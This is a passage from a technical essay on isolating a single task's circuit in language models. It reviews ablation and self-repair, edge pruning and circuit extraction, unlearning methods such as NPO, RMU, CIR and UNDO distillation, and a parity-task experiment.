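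If a head contributes 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, then self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in several families of models, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes it overshot, and the model did better without the head. No fixed correction to the ablation score would therefore account for self-repair.

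Part of the compensation comes from rescaling rather than from backup components. Before a transformer computes its final scores, it rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the rescaling enlarges everything left in it, including other contributions to the right answer. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this accounts for perhaps 30% of the self-repair of direct effects.

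Call the head in that example A, and suppose that a later head B does nothing unless A is removed, in which case B supplies the missing 0.3. For simplicity, I measure ablation by the drop in the correct token's score. Ablating A alone then gives a drop of 0.2, and ablating B alone gives zero. Someone who scores each head only once will expect a drop of 0.2 from removing both, but the actual drop is 0.5. Scoring again after each removal prevents this mistake. B is removed first because its score is lowest, which raises A's score from 0.2 to 0.5, so A is kept.

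But rescoring does not always keep the right head. Suppose instead that B normally contributes 0.25 as well as serving as a backup. A has the lower score, 0.2 against 0.25, so A is removed first. B then contributes 0.55 and becomes too important to remove. The narrowed model still does the task reasonably well, but it relies on B for work that A did in the original. Premise 3 has therefore failed even though the remaining weights were not retrained. A partial check is to put each removed component back into the finished model, one at a time, and see whether B's contribution shrinks when A returns.

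The evidence that repeated scoring helps is weaker than this reasoning suggests. In a comparison on the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, scoring the components once and making every cut from those scores did slightly better at first, by a margin close to statistical error. It went wrong only in the later stages, when accuracy on code rose over several successive cuts that should have lowered it. Narrowing a model to one task means continuing well into those later stages, so the extra measurements are worthwhile.

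### Circuit discovery leaves the weights alone

Circuit discovery also removes what a task does not need, but only during the experiment and without changing the model's weights. The researcher runs the model, replaces some of the signals passing between its components, and looks for the smallest set of connections that must carry their original signals for the model to still do the task.

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, turn this search into a training problem in which only the switches on the connections are trainable. As in the comparison of arithmetic and grammar circuits, each prompt comes with a corrupted version. If y_j is component j's output on the real prompt and ỹ_j its output on the corrupted one, component i receives

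input to i = Σ_j [ z_ji × y_j + (1 − z_ji) × ỹ_j ]

where z_ji is a switch between 0 and 1. At 1 the connection carries the real signal, and at 0 it carries the corrupted one. Training adjusts the switches so that the outputs stay close to the full model's while as many switches as possible go to 0, and the researchers round each switch to 0 or 1 at the end.

Edge pruning adjusts all the switches together, so it can account for how connections depend on each other. An older method, ACDC, tests connections one after another, and a faster one, EAP, scores them all at once with gradients, much as the attribution score does for neurons. Bhaskar and colleagues compared the three on the name task in GPT-2 Small, using 200 examples and removing 96.6% of the connections each time. They measured the mismatch between circuit and model with the KL divergence, which is 0 for identical predictions and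 would be about 0.69 for a coin toss between the two names. EAP took 21 seconds and left a mismatch of 3.47. ACDC took more than five hours and reached 0.92. Edge pruning took 46 minutes and reached 0.25. It also recovered the exact circuits of two small transformers, which were already known because the researchers had compiled the transformers from known programs.

Edge pruning also works on much larger models, though running it on CodeLlama-13B, a 13-billion-parameter model for code, took 32 high-end graphics processors. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(not False) and True". Edge pruning kept 1,041 of the model's 3.87 million connections for prompts that gave an instruction and 1,464 for prompts that gave worked examples. Accuracy fell from 82% to 79% on the instruction prompts and from 89% to 87% on the worked-example prompts. The two circuits shared 653 connections, and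 with only those, the model still answered 72.5% of the instruction prompts correctly. The model therefore appears to use much the same circuit for both kinds of prompt, and a retain set could reasonably include both.

A circuit of 1,041 connections is not a narrowed model, however, because the model's other connections still carry signals from the corrupted prompt. Bhaskar and colleagues also warn that a circuit can match the model's outputs perfectly and still misrepresent how the model computes them.

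### Turning a circuit into a separate model

García-Carrasco, Maté and Trujillo (2025) report in *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* that simply deleting everything outside a discovered circuit wrecks the model, so their algorithm deletes components as it searches for the circuit. It starts at the last layer of GPT-2 Small and works backwards, one head or feed-forward block at a time. It temporarily replaces the component's output and measures how much further the predictions drift from the original model's, again by KL divergence. If the extra drift is below a threshold α, the algorithm permanently removes the component before testing the next one.

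Working backwards helps the algorithm remove backups rather than the components they replace, though the researchers don't discuss this. A backup sits downstream of the original component, so the algorithm tests the backup while the original is still working. In the example with heads A and B, any threshold between 0.25 and 0.5 would remove B and keep A.

The researchers could remove far more of the model when they replaced a component's output with its average rather than with zero. With zero, the model for completing acronyms could shrink by at most 20% before its accuracy collapsed. Because the average is a constant, they could delete the component and add that constant to the residual stream in its place. The table gives their results with averages on three tasks: the last letter of a three-letter acronym, the name task, and completing "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17"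 with a later year. The last column gives the share of attention heads from earlier, hand-traced circuits that survived the pruning.

| Task | Units tested | Reduction in size | Accuracy | Known heads kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acronyms | Heads | 33% | 99.9% | 20% |
| Acronyms | Heads and blocks | 64% | 78.6% | 40% |
| Names | Heads | 29% | 100% | 57% |
| Names | Heads and blocks | 72% | 96.5% | 36% |
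| Later year | Heads | 33% | 100% | 38% |
| Later year | Heads and blocks | 83% | 99.8% | 25% |

These are standalone models that nobody retrained, yet most of them lack the majority of the heads that earlier researchers had identified as part of the mechanism. García-Carrasco and colleagues argue that many of the missing heads contributed little, and that an average can replace some of the others. The second explanation is a problem for anyone studying the mechanism in the small model. Every prompt in the acronym task has the same layout, so a head that detects the layout will have nearly the same output each time. Replacing that head with its average output keeps its part of the mechanism as a constant, which hides the head's role and will be wrong if the layout changes.

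The researchers tested how small, fast and accurate their models were, but not what else they could do. A model with only two or three attention heads left probably couldn't do much else, but the specification in the previous section would still require the test.

### Other skills inside the circuit

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Skill Path* that circuits found on realistic text include parts that serve other skills, because the examples also involve those skills. One of their prompts is "Generate a question with a", which GPT-2 Small continues with "question". They wanted to isolate induction, the skill of finding an earlier occurrence of a word and repeating what followed it. But the rest of the sentence also makes "question" likely, and so, to some extent, does the final word alone. A circuit that reproduces the model's output has to include all three influences. High task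 accuracy can't reveal the unwanted parts, because they help produce the right answer.

Their remedy is to find a circuit for each prompt and for two altered versions, one that keeps the other influences in the text but not the skill, and one that keeps only the final word's influence. They then look at paths, meaning chains of components through which a signal travels. A path's skill effect is the share of prompts for which the path appears in the original circuit and in neither of the other two:

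skill effect = (prompts where the path is in the original circuit only) / (all prompts)

The method keeps the paths that score above a threshold. Removing a skill's own paths from its circuit left the model giving its original answer at most 1% of the time, compared with 18–30% after removing 500 random paths. The selected paths can't reproduce the model's output on their own, so they are closer to an annotated part of the circuit than to a working model. The evidence comes only from GPT-2 Small. The search is also slow, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of layers.

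Pruning keeps whatever the examples in the retain set use, even if the researcher doesn't consider it part of the task. Using bare sums such as "47 + 58 =" instead of sentences reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. A model may complete some sums partly because certain numbers are common after an equals sign. Prompts such as "? + ? =", which contain nothing to add, would show which components make those numbers more likely.

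The same four researchers have also tried to work out which components can be removed. *CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) finds one circuit for the forget set and another for the retain set, and translates both into logic. Some components act like an AND gate, which needs all its inputs, and others like an OR gate, which needs only one. A program called a SAT solver then looks for a way to switch components on or off so that the forget circuit fails and the retain circuit works.

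Suppose, for example, that the forget circuit works if component A or B is on, and the retain circuit works only if B and C are both on. Breaking the forget circuit requires switching off both A and B, while preserving the retain circuit requires leaving B and C on. A is therefore a forget component and can be removed, and C is a retain component and must stay. B is a conflict component because it would have to be both off and on.

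In real models, conflict neurons outnumber forget neurons. With questions about cyberattacks as the forget set and a sentiment test as the retain set, 3.7% of the units in a seven-billion-parameter model were forget neurons, in CLUE's terms, and 44.2% were conflict neurons. With a pronoun test as the retain set, the shares were 15.7% and 32.3%. Some of the overlap may come from the circuits' coarse nodes, which can be as large as a feed-forward block. But these forget sets cover only one area of knowledge. If the forget set were everything except addition, I would expect most of the addition circuit to conflict with something in it.

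Cutting can't resolve a conflict, so CLUE retrains the conflicting components on both datasets at once. In the sentiment example, the share of conflict neurons then fell to 28.0%. Chen and colleagues interpret this as the two circuits moving to places where they overlap less, which circuit isolation can't allow.

### Which unit, and which replacement

The choice of replacement value depends first on whether the component must be permanently deleted. Only a constant allows this. The other values come from running the full model on a second prompt, so they suit experiments on an intact model.

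| Replacement | What the rest of the model receives | Permanent deletion? | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Nothing | Yes | Neurons that are silent most of the time |
| Mean | The component's average output | Yes | Heads and feed-forward blocks |
| Optimal | The constant that harms the task least | Yes | A final circuit, when there is time to train the constants |
| Resampled | The output on a random other prompt | No | Checking that a component's specific content matters |
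| Counterfactual | The output on a matched prompt with a different answer | No | Finding what separates one answer from another |

Li and Janson explain why the choice of replacement has such large effects. Researchers ablate a component to measure the effect of deleting its information about the prompt, but the replacement can also mislead later components, which Li and Janson call spoofing. A resampled output may carry a name from another prompt, and a zero may be a value that never occurred in training. They use gradient descent to find the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones. On the name task, for the median head or block, this optimal constant caused only 11% of the damage caused by zero, 18% of that caused by resampling and 33% of that caused by the mean, so most of the damage measured with the other methods came from spoofing.

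That is a strong argument for using optimal constants to score components, but a weaker one for using them to build the narrowed model. A constant chosen to help the task can store whatever all the task's prompts have in common, as the acronym averages seem to have done. For the addition model I would use the average over ordinary text, as Gao and colleagues did with their sparse models. This will make the circuit larger, because it will have to keep the heads that recognise a plus sign, which belong in it. For single neurons, setting them to zero may work just as well. Pochinkov and Schoots tried compensating for the average activity of attention neurons, and it didn't work well in early tests.

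Neurons are the best unit to remove when the aim is to separate abilities. Pochinkov and Schoots measured how much more accuracy fell on code than on general text, and took the largest difference in each run. In the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, this was 66 percentage points when they removed feed-forward neurons, 38 when they removed neurons inside attention heads, and 15 when they removed whole heads. The advantage of feed-forward neurons nearly disappeared in Pythia, a family of models trained without dropout, so a trial run on the model in question is worthwhile.

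Whole attention heads are easier to interpret, and most hand-traced circuits consist of them, so a researcher can compare the result with those circuits. Removing whole feed-forward blocks saves the most space, but the neurons in a block serve different functions, so it makes sense mainly when a small model matters more than a precise circuit. Connections show in the most detail how the model performs a task. They are the right unit for tracing the circuit in the original model before cutting anything, so that the researcher has a record of which components the narrowed model should contain.

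## Training the other knowledge away

Pruning keeps or removes a component, so it can't separate two abilities that use the same neuron. Training can, because it changes individual weights. Ideally, it would erase what the neuron contributes to French words and leave what it contributes to digits. But training could also move the addition work to other neurons and let this one decay, and we might not detect that by measuring accuracy on sums.

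Most of the methods below come from ordinary unlearning, so the formulas here swap the roles of the two datasets. L_task is the average loss on the retain set, and L_rest is the average loss on the forget set.

### Gradient ascent

Ordinary training lowers the loss by moving the weights a small step against the gradient. Gradient ascent takes the opposite step on the forget set, which raises the loss there. Researchers usually combine it with ordinary training on the retain set, a method called gradient difference:

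minimise L_task − L_rest

L_rest has no upper limit, so training keeps pushing it up even after the model has forgotten enough. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin et al., 2024) shows that in a simple classifier, the gradient for an example stays about the same size after the model has forgotten it, so the weights keep moving at a steady rate. On a benchmark of invented author biographies, gradient ascent without a retain loss soon destroyed the model's general abilities and left it producing gibberish.

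Their alternative, NPO, replaces −L_rest with

(2/β) × average of ln(1 + r^β)

where r is the probability the model now gives to a forget-set answer, divided by the probability the original model gave it, and β is a positive constant. The gradient is the gradient-ascent one multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This factor starts at 1. With β = 1, it has dropped to about 0.02 by the time the answer is a hundred times less likely than before, so forgotten examples almost stop moving the weights.

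NPO could forget 50% to 90% of the biographies with reasonable results, whereas older methods struggled with 10%. But the model had learned these biographies in a recent round of extra training, and removing them is probably much easier than removing French, so the result may not carry over to forgetting everything except one task. *RepSelect* (Sondej, Yang and Mahdi, 2026) avoids benchmarks of this kind because knowledge added by extra training may make unlearning look more robust than it is.

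Another way to prevent runaway training is to give it a fixed target. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested MaxEnt, which trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on the forget set. They used it to make a small model forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction. The model ended up with 1.3% accuracy on the operations it was meant to forget and 80% on those it was meant to keep, so training can suppress one kind of arithmetic and largely spare another.

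None of these objectives refers to components. The forget term changes any weight that helps with French, including weights that addition uses, and the retain term corrects the damage only when it affects the answers to sums. A small change could also satisfy the objectives while leaving the French circuits intact. A few neurons could detect text that doesn't look like a sum and add enough noise to ruin the prediction. Sondej, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN*, suspect that ordinary unlearning does something similar. In their account, unwanted circuits become dormant, and once they no longer affect the output, the gradient can't be used to find and erase them.

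Much of what remains after training may be dormant, so a researcher can't identify the task circuit just by inspecting the resulting model. Comparing the weights before and after training doesn't solve this, because the difference combines the removal of French with repairs to addition.

### Representation misdirection

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) changes the model's internal vectors instead of its answers. Let h(x) be the vector in the residual stream after a chosen layer, and h_0(x) the vector the original model had there. As *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes it, RMU pushes the vectors for forget-set text towards a fixed random vector and holds the others where they were. With the roles reversed, the objective is

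minimise average ‖h(x_rest) − c·u‖² + α × average ‖h(x_task) − h_0(x_task)‖²

Here u is a random vector of length 1 chosen before training, c sets how far to push, and α sets the weight of the retain term. Both terms are squared distances.

The method developed from work on *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Instead of the random direction, an early version used the difference between the model's vectors for "You are a novice at" and "You are an expert at" a hazardous subject. It computed the loss at one layer and trained only that layer and the two before it. In a seven-billion-parameter model, accuracy on the biology questions fell from 65.5% to 29.3%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on general exam questions fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%.

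RMU's retain term supports premise 3, that unlearning leaves the task's machinery unchanged, unusually well. If the term reaches zero, the later layers receive exactly the same vectors for every sum as before. If the researcher also trains only the three layers around the target, the later layers keep their original weights and finish each sum as the original model did.

But this also makes RMU a poor way to isolate a circuit. The later layers still contain the circuits that process French, which now receive meaningless input. Evidence discussed later suggests that much of RMU's effect is shallow in this way. Someone studying the changed layers could learn how the model distinguishes sums from other text, but little about how it adds.

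Variants of RMU don't obviously fix this. *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats the target layer and the trainable layers as separate choices, so a researcher could spread the changes across the whole model. But the objective would still reward scrambling the vectors at one layer, not erasing anything in later layers. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) criticises the random push as non-selective and limits it to dimensions that matter for the forget set, but those may be most of the dimensions when the forget set covers nearly everything.

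The early version worked better when the retain text was quite different from the forget text, because similar text taught the model some of what it was meant to forget. Sums are unlike French prose but very similar to subtractions, so putting subtraction in the forget set would make the two terms pull nearly identical vectors in different directions.

### Training on the task under a group-lasso penalty

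A researcher can also do without a forget set. Michaud and colleagues train the model on the chosen task alone, with a penalty on the size of every component. If g is a group of weights, such as all the weights into and out of one neuron, the group-lasso penalty is

R(θ) = Σ_g √( Σ_{i in g} θ_i² )

and the objective is

minimise L_task + λ × R(θ)

The square root gives the length of each group's weight vector, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The group-lasso penalty pushes a group's length toward zero with the same force however short it gets. If the task doesn't need a neuron, all its weights shrink together until the researcher can delete it. A more common penalty, on the squared weights, weakens as the weights approach zero and leaves many of them small but nonzero.

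If a neuron helps with both addition and French, training on addition keeps it in the model. The penalty still shrinks any of its outgoing weights that matter only for French, because this reduces the group's norm without hurting addition. Group lasso can therefore remove one function of a shared neuron while preserving another, but anything both tasks use in exactly the same way will remain.

The same penalty also rewards rearranging the addition circuit. For example, two neurons might respond to the same signal and push the prediction in the same direction. If each has an incoming weight of 2 and an outgoing weight of 1, as in the earlier scoring example, together they add 4 to the margin for an input of 1. Their combined penalty is 2√5, or about 4.47. A single neuron with weights of about 2.83 and 1.41 would also add 4, but its penalty would be only about 3.16. Training can therefore lower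 the objective by merging the two neurons, even though the original model used both.

Michaud and colleagues intend the penalty to have this effect, because gathering a task's features into fewer neurons should make the rest easier to prune. The next section covers how well that worked. The result is the easiest to interpret of any method here, since most of what survives contributes to addition. But it may be a simplified version of the original mechanism, with duplicates merged and work moved from one neuron to another.

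### Low-rank editing

Fu, Duan and Cai (2026), in *SCALPEL*, remove a capability with a deliberately small change to the weights. They leave each original weight matrix W_0 frozen and train an addition to it, using a technique called LoRA:

output = W_0 x + (α/r) × B A x

Matrix A reduces the input x to r numbers, and matrix B turns them back into a full-sized vector. Fu and colleagues use r = 2, so the edit can change each weight matrix's output in only two directions. They set the scaling constant α to 16.

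The edit is trained on questions with one correct and one incorrect answer. In simplified form, its objective is

minimise [ln p(correct) − ln p(incorrect)] + λ_1 T + λ_2 N + λ_3 S

T is the average squared size of the edit's output on general text, and it keeps the edit nearly inactive there. N is the average squared value of the weights in A and B, and S is their average absolute value. N and S keep the edit small and concentrate it in fewer places.

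The bracketed term is meant to make the two answers equally likely. As written, though, it keeps falling past that point, so it also rewards a model for preferring the wrong answer. A model that reliably chooses the wrong answer still has the knowledge. Squaring the difference would remove this incentive.

On Llama-3.2-1B, SCALPEL weakened but did not eliminate five abilities, including translation and completing a sentence with the right name. Accuracy on these tasks fell by 20 to 43 percentage points, while perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts ordinary text, stayed within 0.1 of its original 11.1. Methods that added noise to components chosen by standard interpretability scores did much more harm, and one raised perplexity to 210 on the name task. But each task's test set had only about 20 to 40 examples, so the 20-point drop in translation represents four to eight answers.

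Fu and colleagues see this as evidence that capabilities occupy low-dimensional subspaces, meaning a few directions in the space of possible weights. The inference is shaky, because changing the weights along a few directions can disable a capability that depends on many more. They acknowledge that other directions, or a smaller set, might also disable a capability.

The edit can still help with interpreting the model. Fu and colleagues measure the size of BA in each layer to see where removing a capability takes the largest change. The changes were largest in early layers for grammatical word forms and in later layers for sentence structure. The researchers also compare the edits for different tasks by correlating the weights in A and B directly. Comparing the products would be safer, because different pairs of matrices can have the same product.

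SCALPEL removes one capability and keeps the rest. Applied to addition, it would show where a small change can break addition, which could help check a circuit found by other means. Using it to remove everything except addition would work less well, because a typical weight matrix has hundreds or thousands of independent directions, and an edit to two of them can't erase everything the matrix does for other tasks. But the edit could learn to disrupt all text except sums. If T were computed on sums and reached zero, the original addition circuit would keep running exactly as before, surrounded by the machinery the researcher had hoped to remove.

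### Spillover onto the retained task

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report on the MUDMAN work, reports that unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also unlearned "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. Sondej and Yang later reported 84% for the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Training can make "Paris" less likely by removing the fact about France, but also by removing the model's knowledge of what "capital" means in such a sentence, or that a noun should follow "is". The wrong answer "The capital of Italy is Paris" didn't become less likely, so training had not just suppressed the word "Paris".

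The way training changes a weight matrix explains the overlap. For one token, the update is the product of the vector a coming into the matrix and the gradient g coming back from the loss. The similarity between the updates for two facts is therefore

cos(update 1, update 2) = cos(a_1, a_2) × cos(g_1, g_2)

where cos is 1 for vectors pointing the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. If the incoming vectors had a similarity of 0.95 and the gradients 0.88, the updates would have a similarity of 0.84. Sondej and Yang found that the incoming vectors were indeed very similar across facts, and the gradients somewhat less so. Most of what goes into the update for Paris is not specific to Paris.

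Spillover onto more distant facts was weaker, at around 8%, but it adds up. Sondej and Yang calculate that if the disruptions were independent, unlearning 100 facts could disrupt an unrelated one by about 800% of the effect of unlearning a single fact. They expect the real total to be lower because the disruptions overlap.

In circuit isolation, the chosen task takes the place of that unrelated fact, and the forget set may contain millions of examples instead of 100. Small effects on addition will accumulate if they point in the same direction, and a narrow retain set does less to counteract them. A broad retain set exercises most of the representations that different abilities share, so damage to them raises the retain loss, whereas a retain set of sums reveals only damage that changes the answers to sums.

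#### Disruption masking

Most unlearning methods let the damage happen and rely on training with the retain set to repair it. Disruption masking tries to prevent it instead. For each weight, it compares the unlearning gradient g_u with the gradient g_r from the retain set:

update = g_u if g_u and g_r have the same sign, otherwise 0

The method lowers a weight if unlearning French and training on sums would both lower it, but leaves the weight unchanged if training on sums would raise it. It uses a running average of the gradients from training on sums so that one unusual batch doesn't determine whether a weight changes.

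Besides this mask, MUDMAN keeps the size of the updates steady and computes them on a copy of the model retrained on the forget set. The retraining may reactivate dormant circuits so that training can keep erasing them. In tests on models of up to one billion parameters, MUDMAN outperformed the previous best method by 40%, and most of the gain came from the mask. One test removed Python while keeping ordinary English. For that test, the researchers took the comments out of the code so that the model wouldn't unlearn English too.

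The mask blocks changes that would make addition worse, but isolating the circuit also requires blocking changes that would make addition better through a new mechanism. A mask based on the absolute size of g_r could come closer to freezing the circuit. The progress report lists such a mask among the variants that disruption masking replaced, but the researchers were judging how robustly the model forgot. A variant that did worse on that test might still preserve the original mechanism better.

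#### Collapsing common representations

Masking single weights still allows some damage, because the weights that affect one fact don't exactly match those that affect another. Sondej and Yang noticed that the damage forms stripes along whole rows and columns of a matrix, as expected if each update is a product of two vectors. In their capital-city example, masking by row and column reduced the damage to another fact from 33% to 5% of the intended effect.

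Their full method, collapse of irrelevant representations (CIR), works on directions instead of rows and columns. It has four main steps.

1. Run the forget set through the model and record the vectors entering each feed-forward block's weight matrices, along with the gradients coming back.
2. Find the mean and the principal components of each collection, which are the directions along which the vectors vary most.
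3. Subtract each vector's component along those common directions.
4. Compute the weight update from what is left.

CIR was tested on hazardous biology and cybersecurity facts in an eight-billion-parameter model. It reduced accuracy after a relearning attack over 30 times as much as the best alternative did, with about a thirtieth of the damage to general performance. It took less than three seconds of processor time per fact. At three seconds each, a million facts would take about five weeks on one processor, in addition to the time needed to write them down first.

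Sondej and Yang also found that forgetting survived relearning if it was achieved before the retain loss, a measure of collateral damage, had risen by 0.1%. Later forgetting was usually reversible. That limit is far tighter than the two-point drop in accuracy that the specification for addition allows.

Sondej and Yang warn that CIR may fail for general tendencies such as deceptiveness, whose representations are common. If the target were "everything except addition", CIR would protect the directions shared by most text, including much of the grammar and vocabulary that the researcher wants to remove. It would mainly erase the details.

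*RepSelect*, a successor to CIR, supports the underlying diagnosis. In Llama-3.1-8B, the 50 strongest directions in the biology forget set accounted for 36% of the variation in the retain set. They corresponded to broad terms such as "virus" and common words such as "the". Within the directions analysed, older methods and a simulated relearning attack put 33% to 41% of their changes into those 50, compared with about 6% for RepSelect. Across five datasets and three models, RepSelect reduced the probability of unwanted answers after relearning 4 to 40 times as much as the best older method did.

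A variant that Sondej and colleagues now recommend looks better suited to circuit isolation. It finds the strongest directions in the retain set's gradients instead of the forget set's, and shrinks the unlearning update most along those directions. With sums as the retain set, the update would mostly avoid changing the components that addition relies on, including those it shares with French. The model would keep some of its French, but premise 3 would be more likely to hold. All the published tests use narrow forget sets, so it isn't known whether the variant works on a broad one. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also restricts unlearning updates by projecting them, and reports lower accuracy than RMU on hazardous questions and slightly higher accuracy on general ones.

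### Distillation into a new or damaged model

Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the output probabilities of another, the teacher, without using the teacher's weights. If an ability is suppressed in the teacher so that it no longer affects the outputs, a student that starts from random weights cannot learn it from the teacher.

Lee and colleagues demonstrated this with a 100-million-parameter model they trained on equal amounts of English and Korean. They trained a second model, the oracle, on the English alone. Then they trained the bilingual model to copy the oracle's outputs until its own matched them almost perfectly, and did the same with a third model that started from random weights. Finally, they trained all three models on Korean. The formerly bilingual model relearned it quickly, while the oracle and the third model learned it slowly, at about the same rate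 as each other. The bilingual model had kept some of its internal mechanisms for Korean even though its outputs showed almost no sign of them.

This suggests unlearning first, then distilling the result into a fresh model. In the English–Korean and arithmetic tests, relearning the unwanted material was much slower after both steps than after unlearning alone, and in some cases almost as slow as learning it was for a model that had never seen it.

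Training a fresh student is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model and using it as the student. Their method, UNDO, sets the student's starting weights to

θ_student = (1 − α) × θ_unlearned + α × β × N

where N is random noise. At α = 0 the student starts as an exact copy of the teacher. Raising α shrinks the old weights and adds noise, with β controlling how much. The student then trains on the teacher's outputs until it recovers at least 95% of the teacher's performance on the retain set, or runs out of data. More damage made forgetting more robust and recovery more expensive. At its strongest, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on filtered data, for 60% to 80% of the computing cost.

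The results were less clear for Gemma-2-2B, an existing Google model with two billion parameters. UNDO made hazardous knowledge harder to relearn, but general exam scores were 4.88% lower on average. Other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that the student had too little recovery training, since they used only a tiny fraction of the text used to train Gemma originally.

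One of the researchers behind UNDO has since said that damage seems necessary for robust forgetting but doesn't guarantee it, and that the amount required probably depends on the model and the ability. The researcher also suggests that robust unlearning with little compute may not be possible in ordinary networks, because the weights behind one ability support many others. *RepSelect* disputes this, citing its own success without distillation.

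Both results could be right, but for different targets. RepSelect removed a few hundred facts or examples of bad behaviour, while the bilingual model had to forget Korean, which made up half of its training data. The attacks also differed. RepSelect's attacker trained on related material but not on the facts used in the test, whereas Lee and colleagues retrained the model on the kind of data it was supposed to have forgotten. Isolating addition requires a model to forget something much more like a language than a list of facts, so the pessimistic results are more relevant.

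Distillation solves the problem of hidden French but loses the original circuit. A student that starts from random weights is a new network, and it can match the teacher's answers without using the teacher's method. In the bilingual experiment, the two students gave nearly the same predictions but relearned Korean at very different speeds, which shows how little a network's outputs constrain its internals.

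A researcher interested only in addition could skip the unlearning and distil the original model on sums alone, so that the student never encounters French. But the student would learn from only about 6,000 two-digit sums and might partly memorise them. The researcher would need to test it on the quarter of sums held back from training to detect this. The student's circuit would show one way to learn addition from the original model's answers. The researcher would still have to find the original's circuit to check whether it adds in the same way.

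A lightly damaged student is a less clear case. With α at 0.2, each weight keeps four-fifths of its old value, so recovery training might repair the original addition circuit. With α at 0.8, it is more likely to rebuild much of it. Lee and colleagues measured performance and relearning, and we can't tell from those measurements at what α training shifts from repairing the circuit to rebuilding it.

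### How the methods compare

The table compares the methods as tools for isolating one task. Its entries on selectivity and distance are based mainly on how each method works, not on an experiment that tested them together.

| Method | Cost | Selectivity | Distance from original weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | Low per step, but sometimes many steps | Poor: repairs the task after damaging it | Can keep growing; NPO slows this |
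| RMU | Low, especially with three trainable layers | Good for the task at one layer, but leaves later machinery in place | Small; zero in untrained layers |
| Group lasso | Moderate; needs only task data | Good at removing unused parts, but may rearrange the task | Large |
| Low-rank editing | Low | Good if the edit stays inactive on the task; removes little | Small |
| Disruption masking | Moderate; MUDMAN also needs a second copy of the model | Better: blocks changes expected to harm the task | Moderate |
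| CIR and RepSelect | About 5 to 20 minutes per run for narrow forget sets | Best for narrow targets; untested on "everything else" | Small for narrow targets |
| UNDO | Up to 60–80% of retraining at its strongest | Depends on the first unlearning step; damage affects all weights | Set mainly by α |
| Fresh student | Up to a full training run; less for one task | Excludes other abilities well, but doesn't preserve the circuit | No inherited weights |

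## Two worked examples: a parity network and a Python-only language model

Michaud and colleagues, whose ablation score and group-lasso penalty appeared in the previous two sections, presented the closest published trial of the whole procedure at NeurIPS 2025. They narrowed small networks that solve artificial puzzles, a handwritten-digit classifier, and a language model with about a billion parameters. The puzzles give the clearest evidence because the researchers designed the tasks and knew exactly what those tasks had in common. The language model is closer to what people would use the method for, but its results are harder to interpret.

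### The parity task

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. Michaud and colleagues use parity to define a task they call compositional multitask sparse parity. Each input consists of m control bits followed by n task bits. Each control bit is assigned a fixed set of k task bit positions, and these sets don't overlap. The correct label is the parity of all the task bits assigned to the control bits that are on. The network has to learn which positions go with which control bit from labelled examples.

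Take three control bits and nine task bits, with these sets:

- Control bit 0 has positions 1, 4 and 8.
- Control bit 1 has positions 2, 5 and 6.
- Control bit 2 has positions 3, 7 and 9.

Suppose the task bits are 1 0 1 1 0 1 0 0 1. If only control bit 0 is on, the bits that count are 1, 1 and 0. They include two ones, so the label is 0. If all three control bits are on, all nine task bits count. They include five ones, so the label is 1.

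A quicker way to get the second label is to take the parities of the three sets, which are 0, 1 and 0, and then the parity of those three numbers, which is again 1. Michaud and colleagues call a subtask atomic if one control bit is on and composite if several are, and they name each subtask by the control bits that are on. So the first label above belongs to subtask {0} and the second to subtask {0,1,2}.

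If a network can already do {0}, {1} and {2}, it only has to combine three answers to do {0,1,2}. Otherwise, it has to find all nine positions, and even if it finds eight of them, it will be right only half the time.

### Harder skills that depend on simpler ones

Michaud and colleagues tested how much the shortcut matters by training networks on a larger version with 64 task bits and four control bits, each assigned four of the task bits. The composite subtask {0,1,2,3} is then the parity of 16 bits. There are 635,376 ways to choose four positions out of 64, but about 490 trillion ways to choose 16.

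They trained 40 networks, each with two hidden layers, on an equal mixture of the four atomic subtasks and the composite one. Of these, 27 learned the composite subtask within two billion samples, typically needing no more than 200 million. They trained another 40 networks on the composite subtask alone, and none learned it within two billion samples.

The successful networks probably compute the four atomic parities in the first hidden layer and combine them in the second. Networks with only one hidden layer learned the composite subtask more slowly, and only 19 of 40 succeeded. Widening that layer to give the networks about as many weights as the deeper ones didn't help (16 of 40 succeeded). But even the one-layer networks learned faster than networks trained on the composite subtask alone, so the atomic subtasks must also help in some way that doesn't involve a second layer.

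This complicates premise 1, that the task has its own machinery. If a network does {0,1,2,3} by combining the answers to simpler subtasks, the circuits for those subtasks are part of the composite circuit. A researcher who put {0} in the forget set would be trying to remove part of the mechanism under study. The same result also means that an obvious alternative to narrowing, training a small network on the chosen task and studying that, would fail for some tasks because the network would never learn them. Michaud and colleagues caution that their task is fairly contrived and that many real skills need no such preparation. Self-driving cars, for example, don't have to train on a broad collection of text first.

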